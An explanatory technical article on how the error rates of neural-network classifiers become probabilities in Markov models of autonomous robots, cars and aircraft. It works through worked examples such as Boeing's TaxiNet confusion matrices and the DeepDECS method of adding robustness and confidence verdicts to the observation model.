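# Robustness verification of neural networks used as probabilistic observation functions in autonomous decision-making

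## From a network's label to an agent's decision

Many robots, vehicles and aircraft rely on a classifier, a neural network that maps an input such as a camera image to one of a fixed set of labels. Separate software, the controller, then chooses an action based on the label. Researchers verify these machines in two ways. Robustness verification examines the network alone and proves that small changes to an input do not change its label. Probabilistic verification examines the whole machine and computes how likely it is to complete its task safely, which requires expressing the network's errors as probabilities. Researchers have proposed several competing methods for obtaining those probabilities, and they disagree about whether robustness proofs help.

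### The closed loop

A robot carrying goods along a warehouse aisle takes a picture at a waypoint. A classifier labels the picture "obstacle" or "clear", and the controller then waits or drives on. That action affects the next picture, because driving moves the robot and waiting gives the obstacle time to move away. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, perceiving, deciding and acting a closed loop. A wrong label can do harm only if the controller acts on it, so the network's error rate alone isn't enough to establish whether the robot is safe. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes open-loop methods, which verify how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, from closed-loop methods, which follow the network and the machine together over many time steps.

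Published studies have examined systems much like the warehouse robot. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, design a controller for a mobile robot that may collide with another moving agent between waypoints. Their classifier uses the other agent's relative position, speed, angle and turning rate to predict whether the two are on a collision course. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analyse an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet receives a colour image of the taxiway and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. One safety requirement is that the plane stays within 8 metres of the line.

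Engineers have well-known techniques for modelling the controller and the motion of the vehicle. The camera and the network are harder to model because, as *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) explains, modern networks are enormous, sensors are complex, and the conditions around them keep changing. A common approach is to replace the camera and network together with a single table of probabilities called the observation model, O(o | s), which gives the probability that the agent receives observation o when the true state of the world is s. For the warehouse robot, the observations are the two labels and the table has four entries. Suppose the classifier outputs "obstacle" for 90 percent of pictures of a blocked aisle and 20 percent of pictures of a clear one. Its miss rate is then 0.1 and its false-alarm rate is 0.2.

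A trained network gives the same label every time it receives the same image, so the probabilities used to describe a classifier come from variation in the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that one position of the aircraft can produce many different images, because light, weather and sensor faults vary. They therefore treat the camera as a map from a state to a probability distribution over images, and define the entry for a state and a label as the probability that an image from that distribution receives that label. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) similarly treats the sensor reading as a function of the true state and a random draw from an unknown distribution that represents the environment. O therefore depends on both the network and its surroundings, and it may change if the robot moves to a darker warehouse, even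 if the network stays the same.

### States, actions and beliefs

In a Markov chain, a system moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds actions, and P(s' | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and under a fixed policy the MDP behaves like a Markov chain. An MDP assumes that the agent knows which state it is in.

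A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption. The agent receives an observation, with probabilities given by O, and has to infer the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the model from operations research into artificial intelligence. Its example is a robot in an office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The paper's observation function can also depend on the action just taken, which the warehouse camera doesn't need.

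What the agent carries from one step to the next is a belief b, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b'(s') ∝ O(o | s') Σ P(s' | s, a) b(s)

with the sum running over all states s. The sum is a prediction: it takes the old belief and works out where the action probably led. The factor O(o | s') then raises the states that would often produce this observation and lowers those that would seldom produce it. The sign ∝ means that the agent finally divides all the results by their total, so that they add up to one. The formula is Bayes' rule, and Kaelbling and colleagues show that the resulting belief is all the agent needs to keep. Given a correct belief, the record of past actions and observations holds no further information about the present state.

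Suppose an obstacle blocks the aisle 25 percent of the time, so the robot arrives with a belief of 0.25 in "blocked". The first label is "obstacle". The two products are 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for a blocked aisle and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for a clear one, and dividing the first by their sum gives a new belief of 0.6. The robot waits. Suppose that during a wait an obstacle stays put with probability 0.7 and a clear aisle becomes blocked with probability 0.1. The predicted belief before the next look is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46. The second label is "clear", and the belief in "blocked" falls to about 0.096. If the first label had been "clear", the belief would have been 0.04. The risk after a "clear" label is therefore more than twice as high when an "obstacle" label came just before it, but a controller that uses only the latest label would treat both situations the same way.

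Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give a starker case in which a robot on a grid of six cells has to reach a goal without entering a hazard, and two of the cells look identical to it. Any policy that always takes the same action for the same observation has zero probability of succeeding. A policy with some memory can succeed by moving east twice, which makes it more likely that the robot has reached the correct one of the two cells, and then turning south.

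The belief's accuracy depends on O. The first "obstacle" label should have raised the belief to 0.86 if the classifier's false-alarm rate were really 0.05, but only to 0.375 if it were 0.5. A robot with the wrong table would still do the arithmetic correctly, but its estimated probability of an obstacle would be far too high or too low.

### What a probabilistic model checker computes

A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes such a model together with a formal requirement and computes the probability that the model satisfies it. PRISM and Storm are two widely used ones. Calinescu and colleagues set this requirement for their robot:

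P[¬collision U done] ≥ 0.9

The letter U stands for "until", and the whole line means that with probability at least 0.9 the robot completes its journey without a collision.

For the warehouse robot the computation fits on a few lines. Let the policy be to wait on "obstacle" and drive on "clear", and let driving into a blocked aisle count as a collision. Write B for the probability of getting through safely when the aisle is blocked just before a look, and C for the same probability when it is clear. Then

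B = 0.9 × (0.7 B + 0.3 C)

C = 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.1 B + 0.9 C)

In the equation for B, the robot misses the obstacle with probability 0.1 and crashes, which contributes nothing to B; otherwise it waits, and the aisle may or may not clear. In the equation for C, the robot drives off safely with probability 0.8; otherwise a false alarm makes it wait. The solution is B ≈ 0.725 and C ≈ 0.993. If the aisle is blocked at the start 25 percent of the time, the probability of a safe passage is about 0.926, and the requirement holds. Changing only the miss rate, from 0.1 to 0.2, lowers that probability to about 0.876, and the requirement fails.

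Tools such as Storm do this with one equation per state. For an MDP, where the policy isn't fixed, each equation uses the best available action, or the worst if the aim is to verify every possible policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the procedure on a children's board game with around 22,500 states, in which players collect fruit before a raven arrives. Storm finds that the highest achievable probability of winning is 0.63. When the probability of each die face can differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the result ranges from 0.43 to 0.80. These small shifts matter much more in this game than the players' strategy does. Small errors in a model's probabilities can also have large effects in a robot's decision loop, or any other loop that runs for many rounds, because the errors can add up.

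POMDPs are harder because the policy may depend only on what the agent has observed. For requirements without a time limit, such as "eventually reach the goal", no algorithm can settle every case, so tools compute a lower and an upper bound on the answer. Volk and colleagues hide part of the board game's state from the players by letting someone steal fruit before the start. This lowers the best winning probability only from 0.666 to 0.660, but the computation takes significantly longer. Definitions of POMDPs also differ. Kwiatkowska and colleagues attach exactly one observation to each state, but they note that a POMDP with random observations, such as the outputs of a classifier that errs at random, can be converted into an equivalent, somewhat larger one of their form.

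*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) notes that provable guarantees apply to the model and not to the actual system. This limit applies to every number such a tool produces. The figure of 0.926 is correct for a robot with a 10 percent miss rate, but showing that the real robot has that miss rate requires evidence about its camera, its network and its warehouse.

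### Calibration

Classifiers already produce probabilities of a kind. The network computes a number between 0 and 1 for each class, and these numbers add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest number, and that number is the network's confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 percent of the labels it assigns with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

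Networks often fail this test straight after training. Calinescu and colleagues say the uncorrected probabilities are typically a poor estimate of the true distribution, and they correct them with temperature scaling, a method from Guo and colleagues. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single constant, fitted on separate data, before turning them into probabilities. This changes the confidences without changing the labels.

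A classifier's calibrated confidence can't directly replace the observation model O in a planner. Confidence is the probability of a state given the camera image, whereas O gives the probability of a label given the state, and converting between them requires knowing how common each state is. In the warehouse example, where an obstacle blocks the aisle 25 percent of the time, an "obstacle" label on a first look is right 60 percent of the time. In a quieter aisle, blocked 5 percent of the time, the same label from the same robot is right only 19 percent of the time, even though the miss rate and false-alarm rate haven't changed. A classifier whose confidences were calibrated in the first aisle would be badly overconfident in the second, while the table O would still be correct.

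### Local robustness

A classifier is locally robust at an input if no change of size up to a set limit ε alters its label. Two common measures of size are the largest change to any single coordinate (for an image, any pixel value) and straight-line distance. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) states the property as a relation between two sets. The input set contains every input within ε of the given one, and the output set contains every output in which the chosen label scores higher than all the others. The network is robust if it maps every input in the first set to an output in the second.

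A verifier checks robustness by computing bounds, because testing cannot cover the infinitely many points in the input set. It takes the range of values each input may have, computes the range each node may then have, layer by layer, and checks whether the output range lies within the required limits.

Take a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, whose label holds while

2·max(0, x1 − x2) − 0.5

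is positive. At the point (0.8, 0.3) the value is 0.5, so the label holds there. Let each coordinate move by up to 0.1. Then x1 lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4, so their difference lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Taking the maximum with zero changes nothing, since the difference is positive throughout. Doubling and subtracting 0.5 gives a value between 0.1 and 0.9. The whole range is positive, so the network is robust at this point for ε = 0.1, and the proof covers every point in the square without trying any of them.

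With ε = 0.2, the difference can shrink to 0.1 and the value can fall to −0.3. This happens at (0.6, 0.5), where x1 is as low and x2 as high as the rule allows. That point is a counterexample, so robustness fails. The boundary between the two outcomes is ε = 0.125, where the lowest possible value is zero.

Bounds of this kind can also be too loose. Let h = max(0, x1 − x2), and suppose a network computes the same function less directly, with one further node computing 3h, another passing h along, and an output of 3h − h − 0.5. For ε = 0.1, h still lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the verifier bounds the first node between 0.9 and 2.1 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. Combining these ranges gives an output between −0.3 and 1.3. The true range is still 0.1 to 0.9, but the method treats the two nodes as independent when they actually rise and fall together. The verifier has proved nothing and found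 no real counterexample, so it should report "unknown".

Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and complete if it also never returns "unknown" or reports a violation that isn't there. All the methods they survey are sound, and many give up completeness for speed. Other methods recover precision by cutting the input set into smaller pieces and bounding each one, or by searching for a counterexample with an optimisation program, but the extra time this takes limits the size of network they can handle. Calinescu and colleagues need an answer while the robot is running, so they use a bound that takes less time to compute, a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes. An input passes if the winning label leads by more than the outputs could change within ε.

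### From a verdict to a probability

A robustness proof thus gives a yes-or-no answer about one input, while a planner needs a probability for each state. The definition of local robustness doesn't refer to states or to how often pictures of a certain kind occur. The pictures within ε of a given one differ from it only slightly in their pixel values, whereas two pictures of the same blocked aisle, one at noon and one under a failing lamp, may differ in almost every pixel. Checking robustness also involves comparing the network's labels only with one another, so a wrong label can be robust. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that network verification methods cannot by themselves establish requirements on the whole system. The two equations for the warehouse robot have no term for the fact that one particular picture stays "clear" under small changes.

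The most direct way to estimate O(o | s) is to count how often the network gives each label in each state. Păsăreanu and colleagues do this with test images whose true states they know, collecting the results in a confusion matrix. Calinescu and colleagues also count, but they first group the test inputs by the results of checks such as the robustness proof, so that each group has its own error rates. In *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) plan directly on the exact regions of the input space where the network gives each label. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) aims to bound the error rates so that the computed probability of safety does not exceed the real one. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) compute how far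 O can change before a given policy no longer meets its requirement. For the warehouse robot, if only the miss rate changes, the limit is just under 15 percent. The remaining option is to use the network's own probabilities and let the agent decide from the full set of class scores instead of a single label.

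## Counting the classifier's errors on test data

An engineer can count a network's errors by running it on test images whose true states are known, without examining the network's internals or modeling the camera mathematically. The size of the resulting table, called a confusion matrix, depends on the number of states and labels, not on the size of the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that developers already make confusion matrices to evaluate their networks, so the analysis fits into their existing work.

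One alternative to counting errors is to verify the network itself, but *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* notes that tools for this also need a mathematical or learned model of the sensor. Other researchers write contracts, which are conditions that perception must meet for the whole system to be safe, but a contract gives no failure probability for a network that breaks it. It is also hard to define a correct network. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that nobody can realistically specify human-level perception in terms of pixels, whereas "stay 5 metres away from obstacles" is easy to write down. With a table of error rates, engineers can state the requirement for the whole vehicle without specifying what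 the network itself must do.

### From counts to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues write the observation model as α(s, s_est), where s is the true state and s_est the label. Let C(s, s_est) be the number of test images from state s that the network labels s_est. The estimate is then

α(s, s_est) = C(s, s_est) / Σ C(s, s')

where the sum runs over all labels s'. If the images of state s are independent draws from what the camera would see there, their labels are independent draws with the probabilities α(s, ·), and the observed shares approach those probabilities as the number of images grows. Dividing by the row total, and not by the size of the whole dataset, means that a collection with few pictures of some state doesn't bias that state's row. It only makes the row less precise.

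Badithela and colleagues show how to combine such a table with a controller. For every state and every possible label, their algorithm looks up where the controller would take the vehicle and adds the label's probability to that transition:

P(s, s') = Σ α(s, y), over all labels y that make the controller go from s to s'

The result is a Markov chain that PRISM or Storm can analyse. Their example is a car on a road of 65 cells, with a pedestrian, some other object or nothing on the sidewalk beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. They write the requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states in which □ means "at every step". For instance, if there is no pedestrian, the car must satisfy □ ¬(cell = 56 and speed = 0).

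In one of the paper's matrices, the network labels a pedestrian as "pedestrian" 10 times in 15, as "object" twice and as "empty sidewalk" three times. A car arriving at speed 10 can slow by only one unit per step. Both "pedestrian" and "object" make it brake, so it needs one of those labels on nine observations in a row and then "pedestrian" on the tenth. The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.0895. (The paper misplaces the decimal point and prints 0.895.) The same network would do far better in a slow car, which has time to recover from a wrong label.

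The chain also shows the trade-offs of changing the network. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the network finds, and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are right. Designers of safety-critical systems usually favour recall. In this example, higher recall makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but it comes with lower precision, which makes the car more likely to break another requirement by stopping for nothing. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either measure alone can't satisfy all the requirements.

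### The aircraft on the taxiway

The fullest application is the study of Boeing's taxiing system by Păsăreanu and colleagues. The system's network, TaxiNet, is a regression network, so it outputs numbers rather than labels. It has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. Its average error is 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. The controller in the model works with a few discrete values, so the researchers divided each output into classes. Position has five classes. The centre class extends 1.6 metres either side of the centreline, the two near classes extend from there to 4.8 metres, and the two far classes extend to 8 metres, the edge of the taxiway. Heading has three classes. "Straight" covers about 11.7 degrees either side of zero, and "left" and "right" extend from there to 35 degrees.

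Boeing supplied 11,108 images. The counts for heading were as follows.

| True heading | Labelled straight | Labelled left | Labelled right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The top row adds up to 7,035. Dividing each count by that total gives 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021, and these become one line of the PRISM model. With words in place of its numeric codes, the line amounts to this:

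true heading straight → estimate "straight" (0.675), "left" (0.304) or "right" (0.021)

The line means that whenever the true heading is straight, the estimated heading becomes one of the three values at random, with these probabilities.

The network recognises a left heading 96 percent of the time but a right heading only 52 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the camera's position causes this difference. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that the camera sits on the right wing. The network labels the plane's position correctly 62.4 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for heading. When a plane is at the far left of the taxiway, the network places it on the centre line 38 percent of the time, but it confuses the two sides in only 8 of 7,024 off-centre images.

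How these errors combine to cause an accident depends on the controller. Suppose the plane starts on the centre line, heading straight. With probability 0.266 the controller turns right, mostly because the network has misclassified the heading as left. The plane is now near the right-hand side and pointing right. With probability 0.199 the controller then drives straight on, usually because the network classifies the plane as centred and straight, and the plane reaches the far right. With probability 0.172 the controller drives straight on again, and the plane leaves the taxiway. The product of these three probabilities is 0.0091. The chain's total probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves is also about 0.9 percent, so nearly all of the early risk comes from this one sequence.

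Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probabilities for longer runs, and readers can recompute them from the published transition probabilities. Within 30 steps, the plane leaves the taxiway with probability 0.21 and turns beyond 35 degrees with probability 0.25. The chain stops at the first failure, so the total probability of failure is the sum of the two, 0.46.

I would not read that as a forecast for a real aircraft.

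The model is coarse because a single turn shifts the plane by a whole position class, about 3 metres. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Boeing's main requirement is that the plane stay within 1.5 metres of the line. In this chain, the plane would break that requirement on its first move with probability 0.39. The real system steers only between neighbouring waypoints, so short runs matter most. Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities, and it began retraining the network in response to the confusion matrices.

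### The cost of admitting sampling error

Each entry in the table is an estimate, and some rows are based on more images than others. The 0.675 for a straight heading comes from 7,035 images, so its 95 percent margin of error is about 0.01. The 0.382 for a far-left plane labelled "centre" comes from only 398 images, and its margin is nearly 0.05. States close to an accident tend to be rare in test data, so their estimates are often the least precise, although precision matters most for these states.

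Păsăreanu and colleagues address this with a tool called FACT. It replaces each estimated probability with an unknown, derives an algebraic expression for the probability of failure in terms of those unknowns, and searches for the lowest and highest values of that expression consistent with the counts. These values bound a confidence interval for the failure probability.

Intervals take much longer to compute than single estimates. With single estimates, PRISM needs less than 0.1 seconds for a 30-step horizon on a laptop. FACT, which computes the intervals, could not get beyond 4 steps in two hours, even after the researchers removed every transition with a zero count. At 4 steps, the intervals for the probability of leaving the taxiway lie within 0 to 4 percent, and those for turning too far lie within 0 to 6 percent. The corresponding single estimates are 0.9 and 1.7 percent.

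These intervals cover only the error from having a limited number of test images. They depend on those images being representative and on conditions staying the same in operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the result as an average-case analysis, which can show that the system usually behaves safely but can't rule out a bad case.

### Choosing what to count

Each error rate in a table is an average over all the conditions that the table doesn't distinguish. The taxiing study uses one table for position and another for heading, and multiplies their entries as if the two errors were independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues say they did this to keep the chain simple, and that a single table over pairs of position and heading would be more precise.

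*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* later built such a table for the same network, and its counts show that the simplification is wrong in at least one state. For a plane that is near left and heading straight, the separate tables give a probability of 0.627 × 0.304, or 19 percent, that the network reports it as centred and heading left. The joint table counts 804 such images, and Boeing's dataset had only 2,693 near-left images in total, so the true rate is at least about 30 percent. The mistake is harmless in this state because the controller turns right in either case, but there is no reason to expect that in every state.

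The same paper splits the images by lighting. TaxiNet gets the heading right in 91 percent of bright images and 54 percent of dark ones. Over 40 steps, for a plane that very probably starts centred and straight, the worst-case failure probability is 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. Using a single table for all the images gives 0.307, which is too high for bright light and too low for the dark.

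Distance matters in a similar way for a car. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) build a separate matrix for every 10 metres of distance, and the chain uses the one for the car's current position. They tested YOLOv3, an image-based object detector, on nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving scenes that the detector had not been trained on. Within 10 metres, it found 31 of 152 pedestrians. Even at a maximum speed of 1, the car met its requirements only around 20 percent of the time. But at low speeds, the distance-based matrices gave roughly twice the probability of meeting them that a single matrix did.

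They also question whether every missed pedestrian should count as an error, because a car that has to stop for a group can do so after detecting any one person in it. They propose instead counting the network's errors on statements such as "there is a pedestrian", which the planner uses.

This can make a network look better than it is. Badithela's thesis chapter, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, gives the example of a detector that finds a pedestrian behind the car and misses another. The statement "there is a pedestrian" is still true, so the result counts as a success. The chapter's remedy is to check the statement separately in patches about as wide as a car. For PointPillars, a detector that uses laser scans, counting individual pedestrians gives 64 percent correct results within 10 metres, checking the statement over the whole distance band gives 72 percent,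 and checking it patch by patch gives 65 percent. These figures come from the same network and data, so an engineer has to justify the unit of counting as well as the counts.

According to the chapter, safety engineers often expect failure probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, and none of these refinements brings the results near that level. In the chapter's simulations, the car met its requirements with probability close to 1 only when the detector found more than 99 percent of pedestrians. The analysis also leaves out tracking, which would let a car use earlier detections of a pedestrian that the detector misses in one frame.

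### A guard mined from the network

The taxiing study also tries to improve the table by rejecting some images. A guard checks each image before the controller acts. If the image fails, the system takes another picture, and after a set number of failures in a row it hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot.

Păsăreanu and colleagues wanted to use a standard check, such as a local robustness proof or a confidence threshold, but could not apply one to TaxiNet. A local robustness proof establishes that a label stays the same, and TaxiNet is a regression network, which has no labels. Its nodes also use a curved function called ELU, and Badithela and colleagues note that many verification tools handle only particular designs, such as networks built from straight-line pieces. Păsăreanu's team did not have access to the training data either.

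They mined rules from the network instead. They ran it on a separate set of 5,554 images, recorded the values of the neurons in its last hidden layers, and noted which outputs were wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. A decision-tree algorithm then looked for combinations of neuron values that occurred only with wrong outputs. One rule combines eight conditions on neuron values and matches 755 images, and the network's output was wrong for all of them. The guard uses the rules that match the most images, and an image fails if it matches any of these rules.

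Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1 percent) pass. The researchers recomputed both tables using only those images. The failure probabilities below were calculated from the two published chains with a 30-step horizon.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position labels correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading labels correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Plane leaves the taxiway | 21% | 14% |
| Plane turns too far | 25% | 13% |

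The risk of turning too far falls by nearly half with the guard, although heading accuracy rises by only six percentage points. Much of the reduction comes from the network mistaking right headings for left ones less often, an error that makes the controller turn a plane further right when it is already pointing right. The network makes this mistake in 10.7 percent of all images of a right heading, but in only 4.8 percent of those that pass the guard. Some other errors become slightly more common. For example, the network labels a near-right plane as centred 37 percent of the time with the guard and 34 percent without it.

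The guard rarely stops the plane altogether. If the pictures are independent draws, the chance that all ten allowed attempts fail is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. The model also uses the same pass rate everywhere, although 95 percent of images with a left heading pass and only 79 percent of images with a straight heading do.

The study is good evidence that checking the network's internal values can make the whole system safer. It didn't test local robustness, so it isn't evidence about that. Its guard also discards any information the failing images could have provided. The network still produces an output for each of those 1,983 images, but the chain has no error rates for them, so the controller can only look again or give up.

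## Making the robustness verdict part of the observation

The taxiing guard rejects every image that fails its check, but a controller could instead keep the label and trust it less. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) proposed a method of this kind, DeepDECS, in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, and Calinescu and colleagues expanded it in a 2024 journal paper. The controller receives the network's label together with the verdict of a check, and the observation model gives the probability of each such pair in each state. One of the checks is a local robustness proof, so the proof's verdict becomes part of the probabilistic model.

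The engineer supplies a trained network, a test dataset, a list of requirements, and a Markov chain that describes the machine as if its perception were perfect. DeepDECS counts the network's errors separately for each verdict, adds the resulting error rates to the chain, and searches for controllers that meet the requirements.

### The two checks

A check for DeepDECS must quickly return pass or fail for a single input, because the controller needs the verdict before it acts. In the first check that Calinescu and colleagues use, an input passes if the network's confidence after temperature scaling is at least 0.8.

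The second passes an input if the network is locally robust there within ε = 0.05, measured as straight-line distance. The proof comes from GloRo Nets, a technique that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, developed. Let K_i be a Lipschitz bound for class i, which is an upper limit on how much that class's raw score can change per unit of change in the input. Within a distance ε, the winning score y_j can fall by at most K_j ε, and a rival score y_i can rise by at most K_i ε. The label therefore cannot change if

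y_j − y_i > (K_i + K_j) ε for every other class i.

The method finds K_i by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. K_i holds over the whole input space, so the engineer computes it once, and each later check needs only the scores and a comparison. Leino and colleagues certified the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in 0.4 seconds. The two other deterministic methods they timed took 5.8 and 2,515.6 seconds.

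The method is fast, but its bound is loose. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the bound exceeded ten million, and the method could not certify any correctly classified test image. Leino and colleagues therefore train the network to keep its bound small. The bound then falls to about 16, and 58.4 percent of the test images are both correctly classified and certified as robust, although the network's ordinary accuracy falls from 85.7 to 77.0 percent.

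Calinescu and colleagues skipped this training and applied the check to a network they had already trained. Their collision network is tiny, with five inputs and layers of 40, 19 and 2 nodes, and well over half of its test inputs passed. Failing the check still means only that robustness was not proved, so the network may be robust at some of the inputs that failed. This does no harm in DeepDECS, which uses the check to sort inputs and then counts the errors in each group, without assuming that a robust label is correct.

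For a network with two classes, the confidence and robustness checks are both thresholds on g, the gap between the two raw scores. The confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)), where T is the constant used in temperature scaling, and it reaches 0.8 when g = T ln 4, or about 1.39 T. The robustness check passes when g is greater than 0.05 (K_1 + K_2). If T were 1.5 and the two bounds added up to 22, the thresholds would be 2.08 for confidence and 1.1 for robustness. An input with a gap of 1.6 would pass the robustness check and fail the confidence check, and no input could do the reverse.

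The published data fit this pattern. Two checks can give four combinations of verdicts, but only three occur in the robot study, because every input that passes the confidence check also passes the robustness check. (The 2022 caption states this relation backwards, but the groups shown in the figure allow only this reading.) So for the robot, the robustness proof gives the controller no information that a second, lower confidence threshold wouldn't. The robustness verdict could differ from that of any confidence threshold in a network with more classes, or with a verifier that computes a new bound around each input.

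### One confusion matrix for each verdict

With n checks there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of verdicts. DeepDECS runs the network and all the checks on every test input, sorts the inputs into 2ⁿ groups, and builds a confusion matrix for each group. Let C_v[k, k'] be the number of inputs of true class k that have verdicts v and receive label k'. The estimate is then

p(k', v | k) = C_v[k, k'] / (number of test inputs of class k)

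The denominator includes the inputs of class k from all groups, so for each true class the probabilities of all label-verdict pairs add up to 1. The result is an ordinary observation model with more observations. For K classes, the table has K rows and K × 2ⁿ columns. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* likewise lets the perception output come from any finite set, which need not match the set of states.

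The journal paper's worked example, a robot that may collide with another moving agent, uses only the confidence check. Of 49,000 test inputs, 5,621 show a robot on a collision course and the other 43,379 do not. The table gives the counts, with the estimated probabilities in brackets.

| True situation | "Collision", passed | "Clear", passed | "Collision", failed | "Clear", failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
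| On a collision course | 2,302 (0.410) | 180 (0.032) | 2,786 (0.496) | 353 (0.063) |
| Not on a collision course | 1,266 (0.029) | 25,095 (0.579) | 8,447 (0.195) | 8,571 (0.198) |

Calinescu and colleagues assume that when another agent is nearby, the robot is on a collision course 25 percent of the time. Suppose the network says "clear". Without the verdict, the two "clear" columns merge, and Bayes' rule gives a remaining risk of

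0.25 × 0.095 / (0.25 × 0.095 + 0.75 × 0.776) ≈ 0.039.

The same calculation for each pair gives the following risks.

| Observation | How often it occurs | Risk of a collision course |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear", passed | 44% | 1.8% |
| "Clear", failed | 16% | 9.6% |
| "Collision", failed | 27% | 46% |
| "Collision", passed | 12% | 82% |

The verdict divides the "clear" labels into a large group with less than half the average risk and a small group with more than twice the average. The average risk after a "clear" label remains 3.9 percent. A robot that may drive only when the risk is below 3 percent could never drive on the label alone, but with the verdict it could drive after nearly three quarters of its "clear" labels. Of the network's 533 missed collisions, 180 pass the check and are therefore in the lower-risk group.

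The journal paper prints different probabilities because it divides each count by the size of its row within one group (2,302 by 2,482, for example), which contradicts its own formula. One numerator is also wrong, with 242 in place of 180. Dividing by the group's row discards the evidence that the verdict itself gives about the state. Inputs on a collision course fail the check 56 percent of the time and the others 39 percent of the time, so a fail makes a collision more likely whatever the label. Putting the printed values into Bayes' rule gives a collision probability of 2.5 percent for a passed "clear" and 6.9 percent for a failed one, which understates how much the check helps. The paper also describes a test set of 4,000 inputs, a fifth of 20,000, but its matrices contain 49,000.

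### What the robot gains

The benefit of the verdict depends on how the controller uses it. In the published model, another agent is nearby for 80 percent of observations. Driving to the next waypoint takes 9.95 units of time, each wait adds 5, and setting off on a collision course adds 2.57. Combining these settings with the error rates above gives the following results for three simple controllers.

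| Controller | Probability of a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Drives after every "clear" | 2.8% | 12.3 |
| Also waits after 27% of "clear" labels, chosen at random | 2.5% | 14.0 |
| Drives only after a "clear" that passed | 1.2% | 14.0 |

The last two controllers are equally slow, but the one that uses the verdict has less than half the risk. Both wait after some "clear" labels. The random controller mostly waits when it is safe to proceed, while the one that uses the verdict waits when the label is most likely to be wrong.

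### Adding the verdicts to the Markov chain

The engineer's original chain has states of the form (z, k, t, c), where z is the state of the machine, k is the true class of the situation, t is whose turn it is, and c is the controller's current setting, such as "wait". The machine moves first, then the network observes the situation, then the controller decides.

DeepDECS adds the label and the verdicts to each state and changes two kinds of transition. At the observation step, it multiplies the probability of each true class k by the probability of each label-verdict pair given k. The robot's single transition to "on a collision course", with probability 0.25, becomes four transitions. The transition to a "clear" label with a passing verdict has probability 0.25 × 0.032 = 0.008. At the decision step, the probability of each action may depend on the label and the verdicts but not on k, which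 the real controller cannot observe. The chain still includes k so that the model checker can identify collisions. Theorem 1 of the paper proves that the new transition probabilities add up to 1 and that the decisions do not depend on k.

The unknowns in the new chain are the controller's action probabilities. With one check, the robot has four, one probability of waiting for each label-verdict pair. Calinescu and colleagues tried every combination in steps of 0.1, which makes 11⁴ = 14,641 controllers, and used PRISM to compute the safety and average journey time of each. They discarded controllers whose probability of a collision-free journey was below 0.9. From the rest they kept the Pareto front, the controllers that no other controller beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. The engineer can then choose among them to balance speed and safety.

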